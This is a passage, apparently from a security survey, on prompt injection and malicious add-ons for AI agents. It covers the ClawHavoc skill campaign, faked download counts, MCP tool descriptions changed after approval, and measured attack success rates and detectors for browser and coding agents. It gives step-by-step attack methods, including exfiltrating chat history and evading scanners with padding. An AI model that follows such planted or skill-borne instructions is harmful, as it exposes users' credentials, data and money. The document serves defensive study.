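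The defaults are much looser once a request has reached the agent. In the standard set-up for a single owner, the agent can run commands on the computer without asking, which the documentation describes as intentional. Agents outside a sandbox can also read other users' conversations on the same gateway, so OpenClaw tells people who don't trust each other to use separate gateways. Separate gateways keep out a hostile colleague, but a malicious web page can still reach the agent whenever its owner asks for a summary of it. If the page then got the model to run a command, as HiddenLayer's did, the command would run under a permission that was already switched on. The project's rules suggest that its maintainers would close a report of such an attack without action.

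## Malicious add-ons: the ClawHub skill registry and tool servers

An attacker who plants instructions on a web page has to get the model to follow them even though they come from a stranger. It can be easier to publish an add-on that users install themselves, because the model is supposed to follow an add-on's instructions.

OpenClaw's add-ons are called skills. A skill is a folder built around SKILL.md, a text file of instructions in ordinary language, and often includes scripts that the agent can run. Users share skills on ClawHub, a public registry that held 65,175 of them in June 2026 (Xiong and Zhang, *After the Party*, 2026). Coding agents such as Claude Code also use skills.

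### Instructions the agent is meant to follow

Suppose the user in the restaurant example installs a skill for booking tables. The agent's software tells the model what the skill is for. When the user next asks for a table, the model loads the full instructions, which might name the site to use and the script to run. *Supply Chain Compromise*, an entry in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of attack methods, notes that a skill runs with the agent's permissions. In OpenClaw, those usually include running commands without asking.

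A skill has much more authority over the model than a restaurant review on a web page, which the model is trained to distrust. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service owned by Google, describes the text of one malicious skill as a directive in the "system prompt context". Even if the agent software delivers the skill file as tool output, it has already instructed the model to use the skill. A model that ignores every instruction on web pages could therefore still follow a malicious skill.

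*SkillGate* (2026) also notes that a skill stays installed for later tasks, unlike material that an agent reads in passing. Because the agent uses the skill in the middle of a job, an attacker can disguise theft as part of the work. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, gives the example of presenting access to passwords as setting up a login.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

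At the end of January 2026, the security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw agent narrates Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026), but a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated every finding.

1. The attacker publishes a skill with professional-looking documentation and an appealing purpose, such as tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarizing YouTube videos.
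2. The documentation lists another program as a prerequisite.
3. On Windows, the program comes in a password-protected archive, which stops antivirus software from looking inside. On a Mac, the user has to copy a disguised command from another site and paste it into the command line.
4. The program is malware. The Mac version appears to be Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, documents, Telegram chats, keys for logging in to servers, and data from more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows version can record what the user types.

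Anyone who reads the documentation and pastes in the command has fallen for an ordinary trick, without any prompt injection. An agent might also carry out the steps itself, but Koi's findings don't show how often that happened. In *MalSkillBench*, a larger collection, 607 of the 703 malicious ClawHub skills used the same trick, a fake prerequisite.

The six skills outside the campaign used other methods. Two had code for searching a betting market that appeared to work, but one line hidden among hundreds gave the attacker control of the computer whenever the user ran a search. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the attacker the agent's configuration file, which can contain access keys.

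Anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill on ClawHub without a security review, according to the security company Snyk (2026). *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that no marketplace linked skills to a verified identity, so the attackers' accounts looked like those of honest newcomers.

### Why the counts differ

Snyk and the Chinese security company Antiy soon published their own counts, Antiy's in a report called *ClawHavoc*. *SKILLLITE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills, cites a much broader search by Liu and colleagues.

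| Who counted | Skills examined | Number found | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 2,857 | 341 | Malicious skills |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 | 76 | Malicious skills confirmed by hand |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 | 1,467 | Skills with any security flaw |
| Antiy, early February | Past and present ClawHub skills | 1,184 | Malicious skills that had appeared at any time |
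| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | Malicious skills |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from public registries | 157 | Skills whose malicious behaviour they confirmed |

Koi's count more than doubled in two weeks, but the registry nearly quadrupled, so the malicious share fell from 12% to under 8%. Antiy's figure is higher because it is a running total. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the 1,184 skills came from twelve accounts, one of which published 677.

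Percentages based on these totals are unreliable. *SkillGate* puts the 1,184 at roughly 20% of listed skills, although ClawHub had already removed many of them. *SKILLLITE* gives the same 20% for a count of just over 800. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* reports malicious behaviour in around 17% of the skills the company analysed in the first week of February, which is closer to Koi's first result.

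The 1,467 "malicious payloads" in Snyk's headline are all the skills in which it found any flaw. Only 76 were confirmed malware. The larger count would include a skill whose honest author accidentally left an access key in it, and might include one that simply reads web pages. *SoK* (2026), an academic survey, gives ClawHub a "malicious-skill rate" of 36.8%, which matches Snyk's figure for skills with any flaw.

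The 76 isn't an estimate of the total either. *Technical Report* (2026), which describes Snyk's method, says the researchers didn't have time to review every skill their scanner flagged. The report also counts copies separately if they have different names or authors.

### Faked downloads

ClawHub showed each skill's download count, and users could easily take a high count as a sign of safety. In January 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, tested how easily an attacker could exploit this. *Supply Chain Compromise via Poisoned ClawdBot Skill*, a copy of MITRE's case record, describes his steps.

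1. O'Reilly published a skill that promised to help users make decisions like Elon Musk. The instruction to run a command was in a second file, and ClawHub didn't display all of a skill's files.
2. A script downloaded the skill over and over to raise its count.
3. When a user asked what Musk would do, the coding agent Claude Code read the second file and asked permission to run the command. The command contacted a web address that looked like ClawHub's own, so the request seemed legitimate.
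4. If the user agreed, the command contacted O'Reilly's server and displayed a warning. It did no harm.

The more than 4,000 downloads that MITRE reports within an hour were fake. O'Reilly explained in The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot* that ClawHub didn't limit requests or check whether they all came from one person. The fake total put the skill at the top of the chart, and developers in seven countries then downloaded it for real.

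By March, ClawHub had limits on repeated downloads, but the security company Silverfort found a function that bypassed them. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how its researchers published a skill for Outlook email and calendars, then faked more than 20,000 downloads. The skill became the most downloaded in its category. Over six days it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies, and each run sent Silverfort the user's name and the computer's domain name. Fewer people were probably affected, since one person could run the skill many times. ClawHub fixed the function within 24 hours of the report.

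Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendars. The agent chose the malicious one because it had the highest score, which was based partly on the fake download count.

Both tests were demonstrations on a released product, but real attackers also used the method. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the ClawHavoc publishers inflated their downloads and ratings. Users had little else to judge a skill by, because 78% of the skills that Xiong and Zhang studied had neither a star nor a comment.

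### Tool descriptions that change after approval

Agents can also get new tools from an MCP server, a program that offers them through a common connection standard called the Model Context Protocol. The server supplies a description of when and how to use each tool, and the agent's software adds it to the model's context window. An attacker who runs a server can put malicious instructions in the description. In an example Willison gave in April 2025, a tool that adds two numbers also has a "sidenote" field, and its description includes an instruction to fill that field with the contents of a private file.

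That month, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) described a version that targets Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and gets past the user's approval.

1. The user has connected the agent to WhatsApp through a trustworthy MCP server. They also connect a second server, which offers a random fact of the day, and approve its harmless description.
2. The next time the second server starts, it supplies a different description. The agent's software doesn't tell the user.
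3. The new description says that WhatsApp messages must go through a certain phone number, with a copy of the user's earlier messages attached. The number belongs to the attacker.
4. The user asks the agent to send a WhatsApp message. Cursor shows the message for confirmation, but the stolen history is out of sight to the right, so the user sees only an unfamiliar number and a short greeting.

The attack works even if the agent never uses the fact-of-the-day tool, because the model reads the tool's description anyway. For the same reason, running the malicious server in a sandbox wouldn't help.

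In a second experiment, the researchers sent the injection as a WhatsApp message instead of using a malicious server. They got the user's contacts, but only after making the text look like the end of a message record. They suggest that models may give tool descriptions more authority than tool results, which would also help explain why add-ons attract attackers. Invariant Labs reports no success rates, and PolicyLayer, a company that sells controls for MCP, classifies the case as research rather than an attack on a real user.

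A year later, changing descriptions still seem to be a problem. A server can send a message through the protocol when its tools change, but the user may never hear about it. In 2026 PolicyLayer was still recommending that software ask for approval again after a change and show descriptions in full, which many products didn't do. It also advised identifying each server by a fingerprint of its code instead of its name. Waxell's *MCP Rug Pull Attack*, another vendor's guide from 2026, also describes tools changing after approval "when nothing re-checks". Both companies have an interest in describing the problem as unsolved, and some products may handle it better.

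Scanning has improved. Invariant Labs released a scanner for MCP servers, and by February 2026 the scanner could also check skills. Snyk used it for the ClawHub study.

A skill's behavior can also change after approval. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes how a security firm published a harmless skill in June 2026 that told the agent to fetch further instructions from a link. After the skill passed every check, the firm replaced the instructions behind the link. A scan of the skill itself couldn't have caught this because the file never changed.

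According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, Zenity Labs found in August that criminals had used a similar method, copying existing skills and later adding code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, but some of those may have come before the malicious code was added. O'Reilly and Silverfort also showed that attackers can easily fake download counts.

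### What the registry's scanners catch

OpenClaw began letting users report skills in early February 2026, according to Secure Blink's *Open Claw marketplace flooded with 341 malicious skills*. Later that month it began scanning every published skill with VirusTotal. TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills* reports that Steinberger announced the change with O'Reilly, whose test had exposed the fake download counts, and VirusTotal's Bernardo Quintero.

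The system computes a fingerprint of each skill's files and compares it with known malware. According to VirusTotal, Google's model Gemini 3 Flash also reads the whole skill and summarizes what it does, such as downloading code or using sensitive data, regardless of what its author claims. ClawHub repeats the scans daily. OpenClaw warned at the time that the scanning was "not a silver bullet", according to ITDigest.

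Unit 42 looked for malicious skills that remained available between February and May and found five. Two, published on 17 May, claimed to help with the trading site TradingView and used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one of them. A third had its malicious command at the start of a file, followed by 22 megabytes of padding to evade the many scanners that skip very large files. Another security company had publicly reported that skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

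The other two would be difficult for any malware scanner to detect because they relied on instructions to the agent instead of conventional malware. One gave financial advice and always recommended products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The second got agents to pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet for a scheme to inflate the price of a new token. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them, and on 1 June it announced that Nvidia would help with screening.

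Xiong and Zhang give the best measurement of the scanners. They compared a scanner based on a language model, one that looks for suspicious patterns in the files (static analysis), and VirusTotal. Two reviewers, who couldn't see the scanners' results, judged 180 skills from a pool of 276. The table gives estimates for the whole pool.

| Scanner | Flagged, of skills the reviewers thought needed attention | Flagged, of skills the reviewers thought acceptable |
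|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 19% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% |

A clean scan is weak evidence that a skill is safe, since the reviewers had concerns about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. The figures don't measure how well the scanners detect malware, because the reviewers flagged any skill they thought a person should examine, including for risks to privacy or money.

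All three scanners assessed 61,990 of the registry's skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these, but all three flagged only 446. Nearly all the flags meant "suspicious" rather than "malicious". Malicious skills are hard to identify partly because useful skills need many of the same abilities as malware. More than half of the skills showed signs of running commands, and a similar share showed signs of using the network.

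Snyk reports much better results for its own scanner. The scanner's most serious warnings caught 90% to 100% of confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 100 popular ones. But the researchers had found those malicious skills by checking what the scanner flagged, so it was bound to do well on them. None of these studies measures how much malware ClawHub's scans have kept away from users.

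### Older attacks on software registries

Criminals had used most of these methods before. Attackers have long uploaded malware to shared-code registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python) under names that resemble popular packages. Koi had tracked such attacks before it looked at ClawHub. ClawHavoc included 29 skills with names like "clawhubb", to catch people who mistyped the name of ClawHub's own tool.

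An npm package can run a script during installation with the permissions of the user who installs it, and Snyk compares skills' setup instructions to such scripts. Snyk therefore overstates the difference between skills and ordinary packages when it argues that skills are more dangerous because packages run in isolation.

The more important difference is that a skill can do harm through plain language, which code scanners may miss. O'Reilly argues that reading a skill before installing it no longer tells a user what it will do, because its effect depends on how the model interprets the text. This is true of subtle cases, but a careful reader could have spotted ClawHavoc's instruction to run an unknown program.

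A few malicious skills would make little sense as ordinary software packages. *MalSkillBench* describes two that redefine the agent's purpose with a script that rewrites its prompt. VirusTotal found another with instructions for the agent to recruit other agents. That skill also adds a file of instructions for the agent to process every four hours. So far, such skills have been much rarer than conventional malware.

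### Whether anyone lost anything

ClawHavoc is stronger evidence of real-world attacks than the planted instructions on public web pages, because Koi recovered working malware. But Koi, Snyk and Unit 42 don't identify anyone who lost money or data, and Snyk says it doesn't assume that every malicious skill succeeded.

Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that O'Reilly's Elon Musk skill stole keys and caused "actual asset losses". This conflicts with O'Reilly's account and with 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, which reports that the skill only displayed a harmless message. Someone could have published a malicious copy of the skill, but the Coinlive report isn't good evidence that anyone lost assets.

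The TrojanPony campaign, which the company AIR Security disclosed in November 2026, comes closer. Since July, an attacker had been publishing supposedly improved copies of popular skills for coding agents. The copies installed a Windows password stealer, and one was still listed on the skill marketplace skills.sh after passing three security scans, as Zahn also reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*.

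According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), 487 public code repositories still contained the malware on 26 November. Most were copies of other repositories, but 20 belonged to real developers, and the attacker had used a stolen GitHub access token to add the malware to them. Those developers lost control of their repositories, but this is a confirmed loss from a malicious skill only if the attacker obtained the token through one of the fake skills.

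## How often attacks succeed: the tests of Claude as a browser agent

Most of the attacks described so far were single demonstrations, which show that an attack can work but not how often. For browser agents, the longest series of published success rates comes from Anthropic, which has tested Claude in a browser since 2025. Anthropic has an interest in good results because it is testing its own product, though it has also published some very bad ones.

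The results include two success rates. The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The rate per scenario is the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. If an attacker makes ten attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeeds three times, always in the same scenario, the rate is 3% per attempt and 10% per scenario.

### From 23.6% to zero

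When Anthropic announced its Claude extension for Chrome in August 2025, it reported a test with 123 attack cases. When the agent ran in autonomous mode without added protections, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded (quoted in Willison, 2025).

By that November, when Opus 4.5 came out, Anthropic had switched to an automated attacker that tries and combines techniques known to work, with 100 attempts in each test environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks that Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded. The extension's original safeguards lowered the rate only to 7.6%, but a new set lowered it to 1.4%. The new set also lowered the rate for the older Sonnet 4, from 13.8% to 2.0%. Most of the improvement that autumn therefore came from the software around the model. Anthropic wrote that a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

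Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes another new test. It used professional testers' attacks in 129 environments, with ten attempts in each. The agent ran inside Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's agent products, and a program checked whether each injection had worked. Anthropic ran the test once without safeguards and once with auto mode, its strongest protection. Auto mode combines probes, which look for injected instructions in what the agent reads, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

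In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 changed the test again, to 110 environments. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different restrictions on subjects such as hacking and biology. The table gives attack success rates per attempt. The 2026 tests used extended thinking, in which the model reasons in writing before it acts.

| Published | Model | Test | Without safeguards | With newest safeguards |
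|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 3.70% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Opus 5 | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.09% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.64% | 0% |

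Only figures from the same test are comparable. Opus 5 has two different rates without safeguards, 3.70% and 2.09%, because the test changed between July and September. The fourfold rise in the table from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 is more likely due to better attacks in July than to Claude becoming easier to hijack.

In the July test without safeguards, attackers succeeded at least once against Opus 4.8 in 81 of the 129 scenarios, and against Opus 5 in 11. But more powerful models aren't always harder to hijack. Mythos 5 failed in 71 scenarios, while Sonnet 5, from a less powerful line, failed in 9. Extended thinking doesn't reliably help either. Opus 4.8 did worse with it in the browser test (31.5%, versus 17.8% without) but better in a similar test of coding agents.

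The September test was also less demanding in that Anthropic took attacks from testing against an older model, Opus 4.7, and used them on the newer models. A low success rate shows that attacks built for Opus 4.7 no longer work well, but an attacker targeting Fable 5.1 would presumably practise on Fable 5.1.

Anthropic tested the browser agent either with no safeguards or with all of them. Neither test covers the ordinary case of someone using Claude Cowork with auto mode off, because Cowork always runs the probes. The risk in that case is probably somewhere between the two results.

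### A safeguard that weakened the agent

Anthropic's September results also show that a safeguard against helping hackers can weaken protection against hijacking. When a classifier suspects that a request to Fable 5.1 involves hacking, it passes the request to the older Opus 4.8, which is less capable of helping a hacker but much easier to hijack.

In the browser test, 29 of 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards against injection. Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5.1 in 11% of the attempts, or about 121, and 20 of those attacks succeeded, roughly one in six. When Fable 5.1 answered for itself, the rate was under 1%. The scenarios that triggered the classifier may have been harder in other ways, so the switch may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic says all the successful attacks were in low-severity scenarios.

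Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from late September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, and its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported an improvement in Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November, so the results for Fable 5.1 no longer describe the newest version.

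### What zero successes can rule out

With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios. The true success rate could still be above zero, because a rare event can easily be absent from a small sample.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. If attacks succeeded in 2.3% of scenarios like these, the chance of getting through one scenario safely would be 0.977, and the chance of getting through all 129 would be 0.977^129, or about 5%. By the usual statistical convention, a rate is ruled out only if it would give the observed result less than a 5% chance.

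The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. When an event has never happened in *n* independent trials, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. Here that is 3/129, or 2.3%. For the 110 scenarios in the September test, it is 2.7%.

Ten attempts in one scenario are not ten independent pieces of evidence, so dividing by all 1,290 attempts would make the limit too low, at 0.23%. Without safeguards, all the successful attacks on Opus 5 were in 11 of the 129 scenarios, where they worked about 43% of the time. If every attempt had had the same 3.7% chance, attackers would have succeeded at least once in about 40 scenarios.

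The limit of 2.3% may be too low, because it assumes that the scenarios are independent and typical of what agents will face. Scenarios that rely on the same trick provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. The calculation also can't account for types of attack that the testers never tried.

An average success rate can understate how useful one good attack would be to a criminal, who can drop the attacks that fail and reuse the ones that work. An injection that worked 43% of the time would hijack about 430 of every 1,000 unprotected agents that read it, even if every other injection the attacker tried had failed.

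### Why 200 attempts don't guarantee success

Even if a single attempt sometimes succeeds, repeated attempts won't always. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, including a test, separate from the browser tests, in which the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

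If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, it would have an 82.2% chance of failure. The chance of failing *n* times in a row would be 0.822 to the power of *n*:

- After 8 attempts, this is about 21%, so the attacker would already have a 79% chance of at least one success.
- After 15 attempts, it is about 5%.
- After 200 attempts, it is about 1 in 100,000,000,000,000,000.

If the attempts were independent, at least one success within 200 would be practically certain. The measured rate was 78.6%, which independent attempts would have reached after eight, so the attempts can't have been independent.

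The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The two percentages exactly match 11 out of 14 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios. The attacker therefore probably succeeded in 11 scenarios and failed in the other three no matter how often it tried.

Results for Opus 5 follow the same pattern. In Anthropic's July computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about nine scenarios would have had at least one successful attack. Instead, about one attempt in 13 succeeded in the weak scenario and none succeeded in the others.

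Anthropic notes that these tests favour the attacker. A real attacker doesn't usually know how the target is set up, and repeated attempts raise the chance of getting caught. But on the web, an attacker can spread the attempts over many pages and users, so no single user would see 200 failures.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

Anthropic's browser tests cover only its own models. For comparisons with other companies' models, its system cards use a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in attacking AI models. Several AI developers helped build the benchmark, as did two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

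The version in the July card has 28 scenarios, in which an agent writes code, operates a computer or uses other tools. The attacker tries to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making a payment. Contestants wrote the attacks. After removing duplicates, the organizers kept 1,130 that worked well across different models. The benchmark estimates the chance that an attacker will succeed within a given number of attempts.

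| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Attempts weren't independent here either. If they had been, at least one of fifteen attempts would have succeeded against Sol about 38% of the time, rather than the measured 20.0%.

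The comparison's set-up doesn't seem to favour Claude. Gray Swan tested Claude models without safeguards against injection, but it reached the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had some. A bigger problem is that contestants tailor their attacks to the models in the contest, so those models tend to do worse on the benchmark. According to the July card, this is why results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't comparable with the rest.

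In September, Anthropic stopped reporting models that had been targets in recent contests. This let it use more of the attacks, bringing the test to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. On this version, the attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 4.8%, more than double its July figure. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, at 1.0%. The lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

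Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in the computer-use scenarios, where attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time. The rate was 0.3% for coding and zero for other tools. Operating a computer through its screen is the closest of the three to browsing, so the overall rate of 1.0% probably somewhat understates how vulnerable the model would be as a browser agent.

### What other companies disclose

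In February 2026, VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only AI developer that publishes success rates for these attacks. The Opus 4.6 system card breaks the rates down by type of agent, number of attempts and safeguards, so a company considering an agent can look up the rates for its intended use.

OpenAI and Google have published other kinds of evidence. OpenAI's 50% success rate for the restructuring email covers one attack and one user request, so it isn't a rate for ChatGPT as a whole. The 32% rise that Google reported in malicious injections on the web measures attempts, not successes. The Gray Swan results for both companies' models appear in a competitor's system cards, and they don't cover finished browser agents such as Gemini in Chrome.

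Without attack success rates from a shared browser test, a buyer can't tell whether Claude in Chrome is harder to hijack than its competitors, even if its underlying model is harder to hijack than theirs. Companies that publish fewer test results aren't necessarily less safe.

Detailed disclosure also lets readers see mistakes. Gray Swan found that some of its tests labelled "without thinking" had run with thinking on. Anthropic had reported a rate of 0.39% for Opus 5 without thinking in the computer-use test. Its September card gives a corrected rate of 3.57%, about nine times as high, although that card also counts answers from fallback models for the first time.

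### Attackers that adapt

A fixed set of attacks gets easier to resist over time, because developers can train their models against similar ones. Anthropic warns that such tests can give "a false sense of security" and has dropped one older benchmark because Claude models scored at or near the maximum. An adaptive attacker, which changes its attack after seeing how the agent responds, is a harder test.

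For coding agents, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. Shade trains on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then attacks the latest models in the same scenarios, making 200 attempts in each. In September, 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded without the probes. Gray Swan then made a stronger version by training it for longer and on more varied attacks.

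| Model, with thinking | Original Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The stronger attacker raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 from under 3% to over 90% in the same 40 scenarios. Even with the probes on, the attacker succeeded at least once in every scenario. Fable 5.1 resisted attacks better than the table suggests. None of the attacks worked in the 2,826 requests it answered itself, and all the successes came from requests passed to Opus 4.8.

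Anthropic regards this as a stress test rather than a realistic threat because the attacker trained on the same scenarios used in the test, which is a reasonable objection to treating 90.93% as a forecast. But the original Shade had the same advantage, so the jump shows how much a low success rate can depend on the attacker's skill. Anthropic's browser tests have not included an equivalent attacker, and it isn't clear whether the success rate would stay at zero against one.

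MUZZLE, the system from Syros and colleagues, applies adaptive testing to web agents and automates more of the attacker's work. It works roughly as follows.

1. It lets the agent carry out an ordinary task and records what the agent reads and does.
2. From this record, it picks out places where an outsider could plant text and the agent would be likely to take notice of it.
3. It writes malicious instructions that fit the task and the place.
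4. It runs the task again with the instructions planted. If the attack fails, it uses the record of the failure to write a better version.

Anthropic's testers choose environments in which the agent will certainly see the attack. MUZZLE first has to find a suitable place to put the attack, which is a large part of a real attacker's job. In the restaurant booking, it might find that the agent always reads the cancellation policy but skips most reviews, so the policy would be a better target if the attacker could edit it. A person writing a fixed test could easily miss this.

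A developer can use MUZZLE's 44 attacks to find and fix weaknesses in a particular agent, but the attacks don't show how often that agent would fail in normal use.

### Near zero on one test, fooled on another

By contrast, in the role-spoofing tests by Edelman and colleagues, Opus 5 obeyed a forged user message about as often as a real one. Both results can be right because the two tests measure different things.

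The browser test measures how often a particular collection of attacks succeeds. If few of those attacks imitate a whole conversation, a weakness to forged conversations will hardly affect the score. That fits the view of Ye and colleagues that models mainly recognize familiar attacks.

An attack's success also depends on how it reaches the agent. Edelman and colleagues put their forgeries directly into tool results, where line breaks and punctuation could imitate the format of a conversation. In the browser test, the agent sees attacks in screenshots or when it reads a page. This may spoil the imitation, as YAML formatting did for Opus 5 in Edelman and colleagues' tests.

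The zero also depends on auto mode, while the role-spoofing tests measured how the models behaved in simulated environments. Auto mode's classifier checks the action, so it might block a dangerous one even when the model mistakes the attacker's instruction for the user's. It would probably help less with harmless-looking actions, such as forwarding an ordinary email, the kind of task on which role spoofing worked almost every time.

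Anthropic's own results show a similar contrast. Fable 5.1 had the best score on the Gray Swan benchmark, but in a separate behavioural audit, the same underlying model was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization it couldn't verify. Getting better at ignoring hidden commands evidently doesn't make a model better at checking claims of authority.

### Solved, or never solvable

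After the July results, The Decoder wrote in a headline that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection, but noted in the article that the zero applied only with auto mode on. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had said the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

These statements conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI was talking about whether any defence can stop every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet, which no test of 129 scenarios could establish. The Decoder was talking about how often attacks succeed in practice, and that rate has fallen. In the July test, auto mode reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.8, a fairly weak model, from 31.5% of attempts to a single attempt.

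Still, it is too strong to call prompt injection solved, even in the practical sense. The true rate could be 2.3% on the same kinds of scenario, and the results with the stronger Shade attacker show that a low success rate can rise quickly when the attacks improve. When Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5, it described prompt injection as "far from a solved problem" and noted that human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do. In July 2026, it was still setting up the bug bounty that would pay outsiders to attack Opus 5 directly.

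## Restricting what a hijacked agent can do: CaMeL and Chrome

Developers can try to keep attackers from fooling the model, for example by training it to resist injections or by scanning pages before it reads them. They can also assume some attacks will succeed and limit what the model can do afterwards. Anthropic's auto mode uses both approaches.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) argues for limiting what the model can do. He calls a 99% detection rate "a failing grade" in application security, because attackers will look for the 1% of attacks that get through.

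### Scanning pages for injections

Perplexity, which makes Comet, has helped build two collections of pages for testing detectors. The first, *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), has 14,719 pages modelled on real ones, but the attacks in them are artificial. The second, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), has 38,675 pairs of pages. Each pair has a page with an injection and the same page without it, so a detector can't do well just by learning which topics are common on pages with attacks.

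A deployed browser agent, presumably Comet, came across most of the injections in the second collection (32,187) between September 2025 and September 2026. Some of these could have come from people testing the browser. About a quarter of all the injections in the collection are in text written by a site's users, and almost a third are in shared documents or messages. Both sources were rare or missing in the collection of Khodayari and colleagues, which came from public pages.

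Chen and colleagues asked 16 existing models whether each test page contained an injection. They also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on other pairs from the collection. The detectors received each page as HTML, as Markdown (text with light formatting) and as an accessibility tree, the structured outline that many web agents read.

| Detector | Attacks missed in HTML | Clean pages flagged in HTML | Clean pages flagged in Markdown | Clean pages flagged in accessibility tree |
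|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 2% | 1.4% | 7.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 21.0% | 21.2% | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 25.3% | 21.0% | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.8% |

The missed shares are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates. BrowseSafe-Guard had the advantage of training on pages similar to the test pages, so it might do worse on another company's data.

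The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of clean pages an agent opens. If an agent opens 20 clean pages during a task and errors are independent, GPT-6 Astra's false-alarm rate of 14.3% for HTML makes the chance of at least one false alarm 1 − 0.857^20, or about 95%. With BrowseSafe-Guard, the chance is about 24%.

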